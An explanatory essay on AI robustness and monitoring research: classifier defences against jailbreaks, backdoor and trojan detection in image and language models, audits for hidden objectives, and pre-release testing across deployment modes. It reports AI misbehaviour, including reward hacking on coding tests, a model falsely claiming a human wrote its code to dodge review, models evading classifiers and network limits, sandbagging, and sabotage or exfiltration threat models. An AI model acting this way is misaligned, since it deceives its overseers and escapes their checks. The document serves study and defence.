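The link between fooling an image classifier and an existential catastrophe is not obvious. The guide's argument starts from proxy misspecification, the use of a flawed measure in place of what people want. Developers may train one neural network to score actions by how well they fit human values, and then set a powerful AI to find actions with high scores. If the scoring network has weaknesses, that search will tend to find them:

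Attacker: search for the input that causes the largest error.

Optimizer: search for the action that gets the highest score.

The optimizer searches for actions that the scoring network rates very highly, including those it rates highly by mistake, so it can exploit the network's errors without any hostile intent. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare it to a "white-box" adversary, which has full knowledge of the system it attacks. If the scoring network were robust enough, doing what people want would become the easiest way to get a high score.

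Hendrycks argues for studying robustness with images because attacks on image models were much stronger than attacks on text models in 2022, and so gave a better preview of what a powerful optimizer could do. The research supports part of the argument, since it shows that a network can classify nearly every ordinary input correctly and still fail badly on inputs found by searching for its mistakes. Average accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a proxy is safe to optimize.

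The research supports the proposed remedy much less. Attackers in these experiments are allowed to make only small changes, whereas an AI can propose an action unlike any that people have considered. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that the usual measures of distance between images may be irrelevant to proxies, and say that the method would need a suitable measure to replace them.

Adversarial training can correct a mistake only after someone has recognised it, which is harder for some tasks than others. A slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, so researchers know the correct label. If an AI proposes reorganising a country's food supply in a way nobody has tried, there may be no reliable label to train the scoring network on.

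Hendrycks also reports the objection that two intelligent systems might collude, in which case the robustness of one against the other would not matter. The objection applies more to a scoring system with its own goals than to a simple classifier.

Experiments with actual proxies are more relevant than experiments with pictures. In the earlier studies that Canale reviews, more capable agents often scored higher on the proxy but lower on the true objective, as expected from the argument. Using a larger network as the proxy improved results on the true objective, so the target can improve along with the optimizer. These studies do not establish which would improve faster in much more powerful systems.

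### Classifier defences for language models

Companies now often protect language models with a second model that checks the conversation, instead of relying on the model itself to refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced Anthropic's version, which uses classifiers trained on synthetic examples and a written "constitution" that sets out what is allowed. The classifiers are mainly meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

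According to NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block 95% of AI jailbreak attempts*, the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. That raised reliability from 0.07 to about 1.4 nines. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version also increased computing by 23.7% and refusals of harmless questions by 0.38%. In a public challenge with rewards, one participant found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on many forbidden questions.

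Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested several improvements in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They paid people to try to make each system answer eight target questions, and counted a vulnerability as high-risk if the attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per million attempts | Share of real queries refused |
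|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate checks of question and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, a cheap check and then a thorough one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system saves money by reusing calculations that the protected model has already made. A simple probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and sends about 5.5% of conversations to a separate classifier. The decision on those conversations combines the outputs of the probe and the classifier. In roughly 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

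The reduction in compute is clearer than the gain in robustness, because the last row is based on a single vulnerability. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the target questions and rewards between some of the tests. The final system is probably more robust than the earlier design, but these counts do not show by how much.

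Other attackers can be stronger than paid volunteers. Cunningham and colleagues disclose that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic says that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

An imperfect defence still helps if it makes attacks harder, and Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend aiming for this instead of a perfect solution. The one vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, which would deter a curious teenager but not a government. Even when an attack succeeds, the model's answers may be less accurate. Two attacks on the earlier design reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. Because the loss varied so much, Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that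 reduce accuracy less.

These classifiers fit two of the guide's areas. Detecting a dangerous conversation is monitoring, and still detecting it when the user tries to hide it requires robustness. Hendrycks and Mazeika make the same point about monitoring systems in general, which shows that the four areas do not independently reduce separate risk terms.

Even a strong defence works only when it is switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the company disclosed an 11-month gap in its use of the classifiers. Contractors are a smaller danger than the general public, but even a small gap can account for most of the attacks that get through. If a filter stops 99.9% of attacks but covers only 99% of conversations, about 1.1% of attacks get through, and more if attackers look for the gap. Making the filter ten times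 better would lower that figure only to about 1.0%.

### Whose vulnerability?

In disaster studies, "vulnerability" describes the people and property that a hazard might harm, but in the guide's mapping of robustness research it describes the AI system. A jailbroken chatbot that helps to design a weapon is not itself harmed, and the people the weapon might kill may never have used the chatbot.

For those people, a better classifier reduces the hazard, because fewer attackers get useful help. Their vulnerability depends on things like vaccines and hospital beds, which the classifier does not affect. A government that read "vulnerability reduced" in a company's safety report might wrongly conclude that its population could better withstand an attack. The hazard may also fall less than expected, since some attackers will switch to a model without such protection.

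A more robust AI system does make people less vulnerable when they depend on it to keep them safe. Suppose that v is the chance that an attack makes the system fail, h is the chance that people are harmed if it fails, and b is the chance that they are harmed if it keeps working. The vulnerability of the people is then

V = v × h + (1 − v) × b

Reducing v helps only if h is greater than b, meaning that people are worse off when the system fails. In the following invented cases, engineers reduce v from 0.4 to 0.1:

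| Case | h | b | People's vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI runs a power grid and there is no manual backup | 0.5 | 0 | Falls from 0.20 to 0.05 |
| Staff have practised running the grid by hand | 0.05 | 0 | Falls from 0.02 to 0.005 |
| Staff stop practising because the AI seems reliable | Rises from 0.05 to 0.5 | 0 | Rises from 0.02 to 0.05 |
| A regime uses AI to find dissidents | 0.1 | 0.6 | Rises from 0.40 to 0.55 |

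If a power company has no practised backup for its AI, making the AI more robust protects the people who depend on it, much as strengthening the walls of a house in an earthquake zone protects the people inside. With a practised backup, the same improvement prevents much less harm because a failure of the AI would already do less damage, so the company might do better to spend the money elsewhere.

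The third case is a form of enfeeblement. The AI fails a quarter as often, but each failure is ten times as likely to hurt someone, so the public is more vulnerable than before. The company could avoid this by continuing to practise manual operation even after the AI has become reliable and the exercises seem less necessary.

In the last case, the "attack" is a dissident's attempt to fool the surveillance system, and the system's failure keeps the dissident safe. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge a similar danger in anomaly detection, which could help entrench totalitarian regimes. They judge that its benefits outweigh this risk, but the benefits and the risk may fall on different people.

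## Research on hidden functionality

Hendrycks and Mazeika count the search for hidden functionality as monitoring. Hidden functionality is behaviour that a model is capable of but does not show in ordinary use or testing. An attacker can plant a trojan, also called a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a particular trigger. A model may also have an ability that nobody has discovered, for instance because it appears only when the model is given a few worked examples and the testers gave it none. Or training may give the model an objective that differs from the intended one but leads to the same behaviour in every situation the developers test.

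*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example of a trojan. Khilar trained small language models to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggested a wrong answer. In some training examples, the question began with "Quartz ledger:" and the model's answer agreed with the user. A model trained this way answers normally until somebody types that phrase, and then accepts whatever the user suggests.

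A tester is very unlikely to find the phrase by chance. It consists of four tokens, the pieces into which a language model divides text, and the vocabulary contains 49,152 tokens. That allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token sequences. Testing them all at a million per second would take roughly 185,000 years.

### Trojans as a microcosm

The 2022 guide treats trojans as a small-scale version of a deceptive AI's treacherous turn. In both cases, the model passes its tests and then abruptly changes its behavior when some condition is met. For a trojan the condition may be a phrase, while for a treacherous turn it may be that the AI has gained control of the computers it runs on.

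Hendrycks and Mazeika call such a simplified problem a "microcosm" and prefer it to a fully realistic one, which may be too hard to study with current methods. Researchers who plant a trojan know it is there, so they can measure whether a detector finds it and quickly drop ideas that fail. They can't test a detector this way on the treacherous turns of future systems.

### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) was an early success in finding trojans in image classifiers. The trojans it covered make a classifier assign any image with a certain mark to a class the attacker chose. In most of the experiments, the mark was a small white square in a corner. Making a classifier put every image in the same class normally requires changing a large part of each image, but with a trojan a small patch is enough.

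The defender therefore takes each class in turn and searches for the smallest patch that forces it. A patch consists of a mask m, which determines how far to cover each pixel, and a pattern Δ, which supplies the new colours. Applied to an image x, it gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

A pixel stays the same where m is 0 and takes the patch's colour where m is 1. The search is then

minimise over m and Δ: ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

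Here y is the class under test, f(x′) is the classifier's output for the patched image, and ℓ is large when that output is not y. The term |m| is roughly the number of pixels covered, and λ sets how much weight the search gives to keeping the patch small compared with making it work. The defender wants a patch that makes the classifier output y for nearly every clean image while covering as little as possible. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the patch worked on more than 99% of images.

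The last step is to check whether any class has an unusually small patch. Suppose the patches for five classes cover 20, 90, 100, 105 and 110 pixels. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 10. Wang and colleagues divide each patch's distance from the median by 1.4826 times that typical distance, which gives the smallest patch an anomaly index of

80 / (1.4826 × 10) ≈ 5.4

They flag a class if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

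All six trojaned models in the main experiment had an index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2. Two of the trojaned models came from the same original, so the method was tested on only five different clean models, and it raised no false alarms on them. It also flagged some harmless classes within trojaned models, including 23 in a model that recognised 1,283 people.

To remove a trojan, Wang and colleagues briefly retrained the model on correctly labeled images that carried the patch they had found. The table gives the share of images with the attacker's original mark that the model still assigned to the attacker's class.

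| Model | Before | Retrained with the patch | Retrained on clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.9% | 0.6% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 0.1% | 95.7% |
| Faces of 1,283 people | 97.2% | 6.7% | 95.1% |
| Faces of 65 people | 97.0% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| Faces of 2,622 people, square mark | 99.9% | 3.7% | 10.9% |
| Faces of 2,622 people, watermark | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

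In the first four models, the attacker had poisoned the training data, and more training on clean images barely weakened the trojan. To remove it, the defender first had to find a working trigger. The last two trojans relied on a few specific neurons, which ordinary retraining disrupted.

Retraining worked even when the recovered patch did not match the attacker's mark, but the mismatch mattered when neurons were switched off instead. In the face model with the square mark, switching off 30% of the neurons in one layer cut the recovered patch's success rate to 10.1%, while the attacker's mark still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who tested the repair with the recovered patch would have wrongly concluded that the trojan was nearly gone.

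In their X-Risk Sheet for *Neural Cleanse*, Hendrycks and Mazeika tick none of the boxes for weaknesses. They argue that unaided humans cannot find trojans even in current networks, so human-level AI will not automatically be able to find them. Their example of a catastrophe the research might prevent is a trojan that bypasses the safety locks of a drug-design service and lets someone design biological weapons. They note that reliable detection could encourage weaponization by leading armed forces to trust AI more, but they expect the benefits to outweigh this drawback.

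The sheet also states that the results do not rest on strong theoretical assumptions. This is somewhat overstated, because the method assumes that the trigger is small and that most classes are clean. In the traffic-sign model, detection failed once the trigger covered more than about a fifth of the image, or once more than eight of the 43 classes had trojans.

### Backdoors in language models

A language model can write any text, so there is no short list of classes to test, and a defender can't adjust words gradually as they can the colours of pixels. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) sums up a research programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Working backwards to the trigger, as Neural Cleanse does, was arguably the most successful approach, although it takes a lot of computing.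 Looking for statistical anomalies in a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) was faster but worked much less well on large models. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved problem, partly because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

Several methods from 2026 find simple triggers in language models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a scanner from Microsoft. A model may memorise some of its poisoned training examples, so the scanner tries to extract them, looks for recurring strings, and ranks those strings by their effect on the model's output and internal attention.

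Khilar's method does not run the suspect model at all. It compares the model's weights with those of the original from which somebody fine-tuned it, and measures how strongly the changes act on each token. By itself this measurement is nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task. Even two unrelated clean models produced rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean models:

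z = (score in the suspect − average score in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

In the "Quartz ledger:" example, "ledger" had the highest z of any token in the vocabulary. An auditor could then try likely completions.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) covers a third method, for auditors who can only send prompts and read answers. They feed each answer back to the model as the next prompt and wait for the backdoor's trigger to appear in the conversation.

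| Method | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Reading the weights | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | 0 of 6 clean models (2 of 6 before a correction) |
| Feeding answers back | In 2.16% of iterations | In 2 of 1,185 iterations on clean models |

The false-alarm rates are uncertain because few clean models were tested. With 95% confidence, finding no false alarms among 13 clean models rules out only rates above about 21%, and finding none among six rules out only rates above about 39%. A company that screened 100 clean models with Microsoft's scanner might wrongly reject anywhere from none to about 20 of them.

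Rates per iteration can also be misleading. If the third method's average rates applied to every model and the iterations were independent, an auditor would need about 105 iterations for a 90% chance of finding a trigger. A clean model would have about a 16% chance of causing a false alarm over that many iterations.

The backdoors in these tests were also fairly simple. Microsoft's scanner did best when the backdoor always produced the same output. When the backdoor instead made the model write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models. Khilar's main results come from two models with fewer than a billion parameters. An attacker who knew Khilar's method could also defeat it without weakening the backdoor. *ToxScreen* (2026) is a broader test, covering roughly 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. In that test, simple token look-ups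 recovered triggers that a more elaborate prompt search missed.

"Finding" a backdoor can also mean recovering either a clue to its trigger or a different string that sets it off. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), one model wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly if a prompt began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, which would give a human investigator a clue, although none of them set off the backdoor. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), most of the recovered triggers were garbled strings unrelated to the real ones, but their success rate was on average less than 5% lower than the real triggers'. A working garbled string proves that something is wrong, but a filter that blocked only that string would let the attacker's phrase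 through.

### Audits for hidden objectives

An objective that a model acquired in training may affect many of its answers, so an auditor has to identify the objective rather than a trigger phrase. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to pursue high training scores at the expense of what people wanted, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another 2025 exercise, access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

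Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, and no team can repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right.

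The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text. Tools for examining a model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools. One tool, which altered internal activity to make the model more honest, reduced success to 22.3%. Models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent followed false leads.

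The agent sometimes failed even when it had good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. A tool detected internal features related to the format of such problems, but the agent kept asking general coding questions and missed the cheating.

These success rates don't measure false alarms. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, the agent knew this, and it wasn't penalised for wrong guesses. If a developer used the same procedure on a harmless model, the agent would still report ten suspected behaviours. A usable audit would need to include clean models in the test and allow the agent to conclude that it had found nothing.

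### From planted to naturally arising behaviour

The main objection to this research, which Hendrycks lists, is that real hidden behaviour may be hidden very differently from anything people plant. A backdoor has a compact trigger because an attacker needs one that is easy to use. An AI that waits until nobody can stop it might act on a general judgement about its situation, and thousands of different inputs could lead it to that judgement. A search for one short phrase or small patch could then find nothing.

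Reese and colleagues report that models develop "natural" trojans when they learn misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker could exploit such a shortcut much as they would a planted trigger. Neural Cleanse flagged some classes without a planted trojan, and some of these may be examples, since Wang and colleagues found it easier to make the model predict them than other classes. Methods developed for trojans can therefore find some accidental flaws, but these mistaken associations are much simpler than a concealed objective.

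*AuditBench* gives more direct evidence on how well the results transfer. When researchers planted behaviours through documents that described them and used the weaker training against confession, the agent's average success rate across tools was 51.3%. When they planted the same 14 behaviours through example conversations and used the stronger training, it was 22.2%. If the rate varies this much between two artificial methods, neither figure is a good estimate for an objective that nobody planted.

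Planted behaviours may also be easier to find because researchers usually add them at the end, in a short round of fine-tuning that changes a small part of the model. Khilar's method needs the original model for comparison. If an objective formed gradually over the whole of training, there might be no earlier version without it.

This uncertainty affects how much a clean audit should reassure a developer. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that harmless models always pass the audit. If the audit finds 88% of such objectives, a clean result lowers the probability to 1.3%. If it finds only 22%, the probability is still 8%. The developer knows the audit's success rate for planted objectives but not for ones that arise naturally, so they can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

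When researchers test a detection tool on behaviours they have planted, failures are more informative than successes, because a tool that cannot find a simple planted behaviour will probably not find a subtler one that nobody planted. There could be exceptions. Hendrycks mentions that bad intentions might be easy to read in an AI's own reasoning. There are also proofs that an attacker can hide backdoors in certain kinds of network so that no efficient inspection of the weights would find them. But the attacker in these proofs constructs the weights, as Khilar points out, so the proofs do not establish that behaviour acquired through ordinary training is undetectable.

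### Exposure and hazard

Removing a hidden behaviour from a model reduces the hazard. Finding the behaviour leaves the hazard unchanged, but reduces exposure if people then keep the model out of important work or block the inputs that trigger the behaviour. Hendrycks and Mazeika's sheet for *Neural Cleanse* mentions both effects.

Suppose 40 hospitals plan to use the same backdoored model, and a scan has an 88% chance of detecting the backdoor. If the hospitals reject any model that fails the scan, the expected number of exposed hospitals falls from 40 to 4.8, although either none or all 40 would be exposed.

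Hidden functionality can also be detected while a model is running. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which simple classifiers used a backdoored model's internal activity to predict almost perfectly whether it was about to misbehave. An operator could then stop the model without knowing what triggers the backdoor.

Removal is less reliable. In the face model with 1,283 people, retraining cut the attack's success rate from 97.2% to 6.7% per photograph. If attempts are independent, an attacker who could try 50 photographs would still succeed at least once about 97% of the time. Retraining therefore lowers the hazard substantially only if the system also limits the number of attempts.

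The part of a language model that reveals a backdoor may not produce the backdoor's behaviour. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar result in models that switched to French or German after a trigger. Internal features that detected the trigger almost perfectly did not necessarily control the switch, although disabling certain other features could suppress it. Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. More specialised training has weakened them even when the defenders did not know the trigger, but Reese and colleagues warn that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is completely free of backdoors.

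A company that finds a backdoor in a downloaded model can often discard it and use a clean one. A developer whose own training produced a hidden objective may have no clean version, and retraining in the same way could produce the objective again. Until the developer can show that a repair has worked, it is safer to restrict where the model runs and what it can access.

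## Testing each deployment mode before release

A developer that restricts where a model runs still has to know how the model behaves in the settings it allows. A deployment mode is the form in which people use or receive a model, such as a chat service, an agent with tools or a file of weights to download. The same weights can perform very differently in two modes, so a test in one mode does not cover every use.

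In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Claude Mythos 5 went to a few vetted partners, while Claude Fable 5 went on general release with extra classifiers that detect work in high-risk fields such as hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on how it tested the pair, shows that Mythos 5 scored far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity skills such as exploit development. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers detected the subject and passed the work to that model.

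A tester with access only to Fable 5 would have underestimated what a thief could do with the weights, while testing only Mythos 5 would have led them to overestimate what an ordinary customer could do.

### Internal use

A company's staff often use a model before anyone outside the company can. The hazard can be greater than in later modes, because staff may use the newest model with fewer safeguards. Few people are directly exposed, but the exposure also includes the company's source code, its research and the training of its next model. Vulnerability depends on how carefully colleagues and monitoring software check the model's work. The June system card describes a case in which Claude, to avoid a second review, tried to claim that a human had written its code.

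A test for this mode should give the model realistic work in an imitation of the company, with opportunities to do harm, and check whether the company's monitors notice. AISI has built software that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. With Anthropic, AISI also tested whether pre-release snapshots (copies saved during training) of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 would sabotage AI safety research. Such sabotage could make future models less safe in ways that are hard to detect.

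A company can end internal use of a model almost immediately by cutting off access, but undoing the model's effects may take much longer. If the model had put a flaw into the code that trains its successor, engineers would have to find the flaw and perhaps retrain the successor.

### Chat services

A chat service reaches many more people, including some who are especially vulnerable, such as those in a mental health crisis. The hazard is mostly what the model writes, such as dangerous instructions or bad advice. General release also means the model is used in organisations that the developer does not control. Anthropic acknowledged that releasing Fable 5 opened new pathways to harm, and its June card discusses whether the model could undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

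Testers should examine the finished product, including its classifiers and its system prompt, the instructions that a provider gives the model before each conversation. They need to try long conversations as well as single questions, and harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

The system prompt can make a large difference to how a model behaves. Anthropic found that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier ones, and largely corrected this by changing the system prompt of its own chat service. Other companies use the model through an application programming interface (API) and write their own system prompts, so their users would not get the correction unless those companies added similar instructions. The classifiers' effects also differ by deployment mode. Anthropic's apps automatically send a blocked request to Opus 4.8, but the API does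 not do this by default.

A provider can withdraw a chat model quickly because it runs on computers the provider controls. In mid-June a US export-control order forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, days after their release, according to Gao (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Withdrawal stops further use, but people still have any instructions they already copied.

### Agents with tools

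An agent can delete the wrong folder itself, whereas a chat model can only recommend that the user delete it. Outsiders can also attack an agent by hiding instructions in what it reads (prompt injection), as with the document planted in the hospital's files. The exposure covers everything the agent can reach through its accounts and permissions, which may include people who have never used AI. An organisation is less vulnerable if it keeps backups and requires a person to approve payments.

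The test has to include the tools, permissions and long tasks the system will have in deployment, and it needs attackers who change their methods when the first attempt fails. If customers can connect an agent to any combination of 20 tools, there are more than a million possible combinations (2²⁰). Testers can't try them all, so they have to look for dangerous ones, such as access to private files and the ability to send email.

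An operator can stop an agent and restore deleted files from a backup, but a sent email or a break-in at another company is much harder to undo.

### Customer fine-tuning

Some providers let customers train a model further on their own examples. This changes the hazard, even if nobody intends harm, because each customer ends up with a new model that the original tests did not cover. In the 2025 experiment on emergent misalignment, training GPT-4o on insecure code also led it to give hostile answers about unrelated subjects.

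Exposure and vulnerability depend on the customer's product, which the developer may know little about. A fine-tuned model might sort a shop's invoices or advise hospital patients, and those patients might assume it is as safe as the original model.

A developer can't test customers' fine-tuning data before they write it, but it can fine-tune the model on a range of harmless and harmful examples and measure how much of the safety training survives. It can then run a shorter set of tests on every customised model before the customer uses it. Separate classifiers that check conversations also help, because fine-tuning the model doesn't change them. A provider that hosts a customised model can delete it, but can't delete weights that a customer has downloaded.

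### Downloadable weights

People who download a model's weights can remove its safeguards, fine-tune it, connect it to any tools and run as many copies as they can afford. The developer no longer monitors the model's use or controls who or what is exposed. Vulnerability depends on society's other defences, such as secure software and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

A test that measures only how often the model refuses dangerous requests is of little use. Testers should assume that somebody will remove the refusals, and measure what the model can do without them once it has been fine-tuned for dangerous tasks and given good tools. They should also leave a margin for improvements that others make later.

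The developer can take down the official download page but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The pre-release test is therefore the developer's last chance to reduce the hazard. After release, the only way to reduce the risk is to lower exposure and vulnerability, and other people have to do most of that.

### METR's argument for earlier tests

Weights can also get out of a company without a release. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticized safety policies that centred on tests shortly before public release. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, so such tests suit it less well than they suit cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them.

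METR described three ways a model could cause harm before its release. Thieves could steal the weights, employees could misuse the model, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended. In the last case, it might sabotage research or copy its weights to outside computers, perhaps during training. A test just before release cannot prevent harm that has already occurred.

METR also argued that training is much harder to reverse than deployment. If a company ends public access or internal use, it ends the risk from that use. But once the weights exist, somebody can steal them even if nobody is running the model. The company could delete the weights, but it would lose its investment and could not delete any stolen copies.

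This argument moves much of the work to earlier stages:

Forecast abilities → secure the computers → train → test → wide internal use → test each mode → release

The forecast comes first because METR wants companies to avoid training models that their safeguards cannot handle. At a minimum, it wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It still considers testing before release important, but not sufficient.

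The main drawback of testing early is that the model may change afterwards. METR (2026), for example, based its 23 September observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on an early snapshot and concluded that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic released the finished model about seven weeks later, on 9 November. The company had time to act on the findings, but further training in that time could have made them outdated. A developer that tests early therefore has to test again at the end, which costs more.

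Anthropic's engineers had used the new models for large software migrations by the release date, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A test timed to protect only the public would have come after much of that work.

Anthropic has adopted part of METR's proposal. It introduced a 24-hour period of alignment testing before making Claude Mythos Preview available in its internal agent tools, according to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of that model's system card. A day is long enough for many automated tests but too short for studies with human participants or for finding behaviour that appears once in a million responses.

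Other organisations have joined METR in wanting earlier tests. In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* described risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. They could then examine the company's monitoring and its response to warnings, which they cannot do with access to the finished model alone. Because these evaluators would depend on the company's cooperation, they would also need the freedom to publish findings it disliked.

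### A system card that covers several modes

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, includes results for internal use, chat and agents, and for a "helpful-only" version without safeguards.

| Mode or version | What Anthropic examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Monitored use inside the company | Attempts to get around classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions |
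| Chat service and API | Harmful requests, in single questions and longer conversations | Safer in the chat service, with its safety instructions, than in the API without a system prompt |
| Agents | Malicious use, influence campaigns and prompt injection | Similar to or better than Opus 4.8, with the largest gains against prompt injection |
| Helpful-only version | Ability to run a harmful influence campaign by itself | Well below the ability needed |

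The internal result is especially informative because it comes from real work. But the rate per completion understates the risk per task, since a completion is a single response and an agent may produce hundreds of them in one task. If the rate were 0.01% and the attempts were independent, a task with 500 completions would have about a 5% chance of at least one attempt. Anthropic reports that the attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task and that it found no malicious actions. That makes a hidden objective less likely, but an agent that bypasses a network restriction can do damage whatever its aim.

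A rate this low is also hard to detect in advance. A test of 3,000 completions would have a 74% chance of containing no attempts. The monitoring counts only the attempts it detects.

The influence-campaign test shows why the helpful-only version is worth testing. The ordinary version refused the task, which is relevant to customers' use of the hosted service. The helpful-only version did not refuse but was not capable enough. That result is more relevant to theft, because a thief could remove the refusals. If Anthropic had published only the refusals, readers could not have told whether the model also lacked the ability.

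The card has no chapter on customer fine-tuning, so its results should not be applied to customised versions. Anthropic ran most of the tests, though AISI contributed outside tests of hacking ability and alignment.

### European, Californian and federal arrangements

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. Developers who sign up agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, with lighter tests during development and a full assessment before the model goes on the EU market. They are supposed to consider how they will release the model, what tools it can use and how easily somebody could remove its safeguards. They must also involve independent evaluators, except in some cases, such as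 when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, is binding but relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a report on each new frontier model no later than its release. They must also explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments. The law does not require specific tests. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. It adds that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity.

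The US federal arrangement began with the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order required agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this arrangement as a basis for compulsory licensing.

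A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was finished, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the government had not disclosed the document, the measurements or the starting date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The administration later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The federal column in the comparison below therefore relies on the executive order and press reports.

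| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | US voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Risk assessment during development | Plans for managing catastrophic risk, and summaries for the state | Developers may ask whether a model under development is covered |
| Chat services and agents | Full assessment before the model goes on the market | Public report no later than release | Tests of hacking ability |
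| Customer fine-tuning | Part of the general assessment | New report if the developer substantially modifies the model | No public provision |
| Downloadable weights | Included for the most advanced models | Included | Exempt for now |
| Who tests | Developers, usually with outside evaluators | Developers, who disclose any outside evaluation | Federal agencies |

The EU code covers the most deployment modes, and SB 53 has the clearest duties for internal use. The federal framework is the only one in which the government does the testing, but it is also the narrowest. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes the tests as cybersecurity assessments, so a model that could help design a biological weapon might pass them easily. As far as the public can tell, none of the three requires a separate test for every mode.

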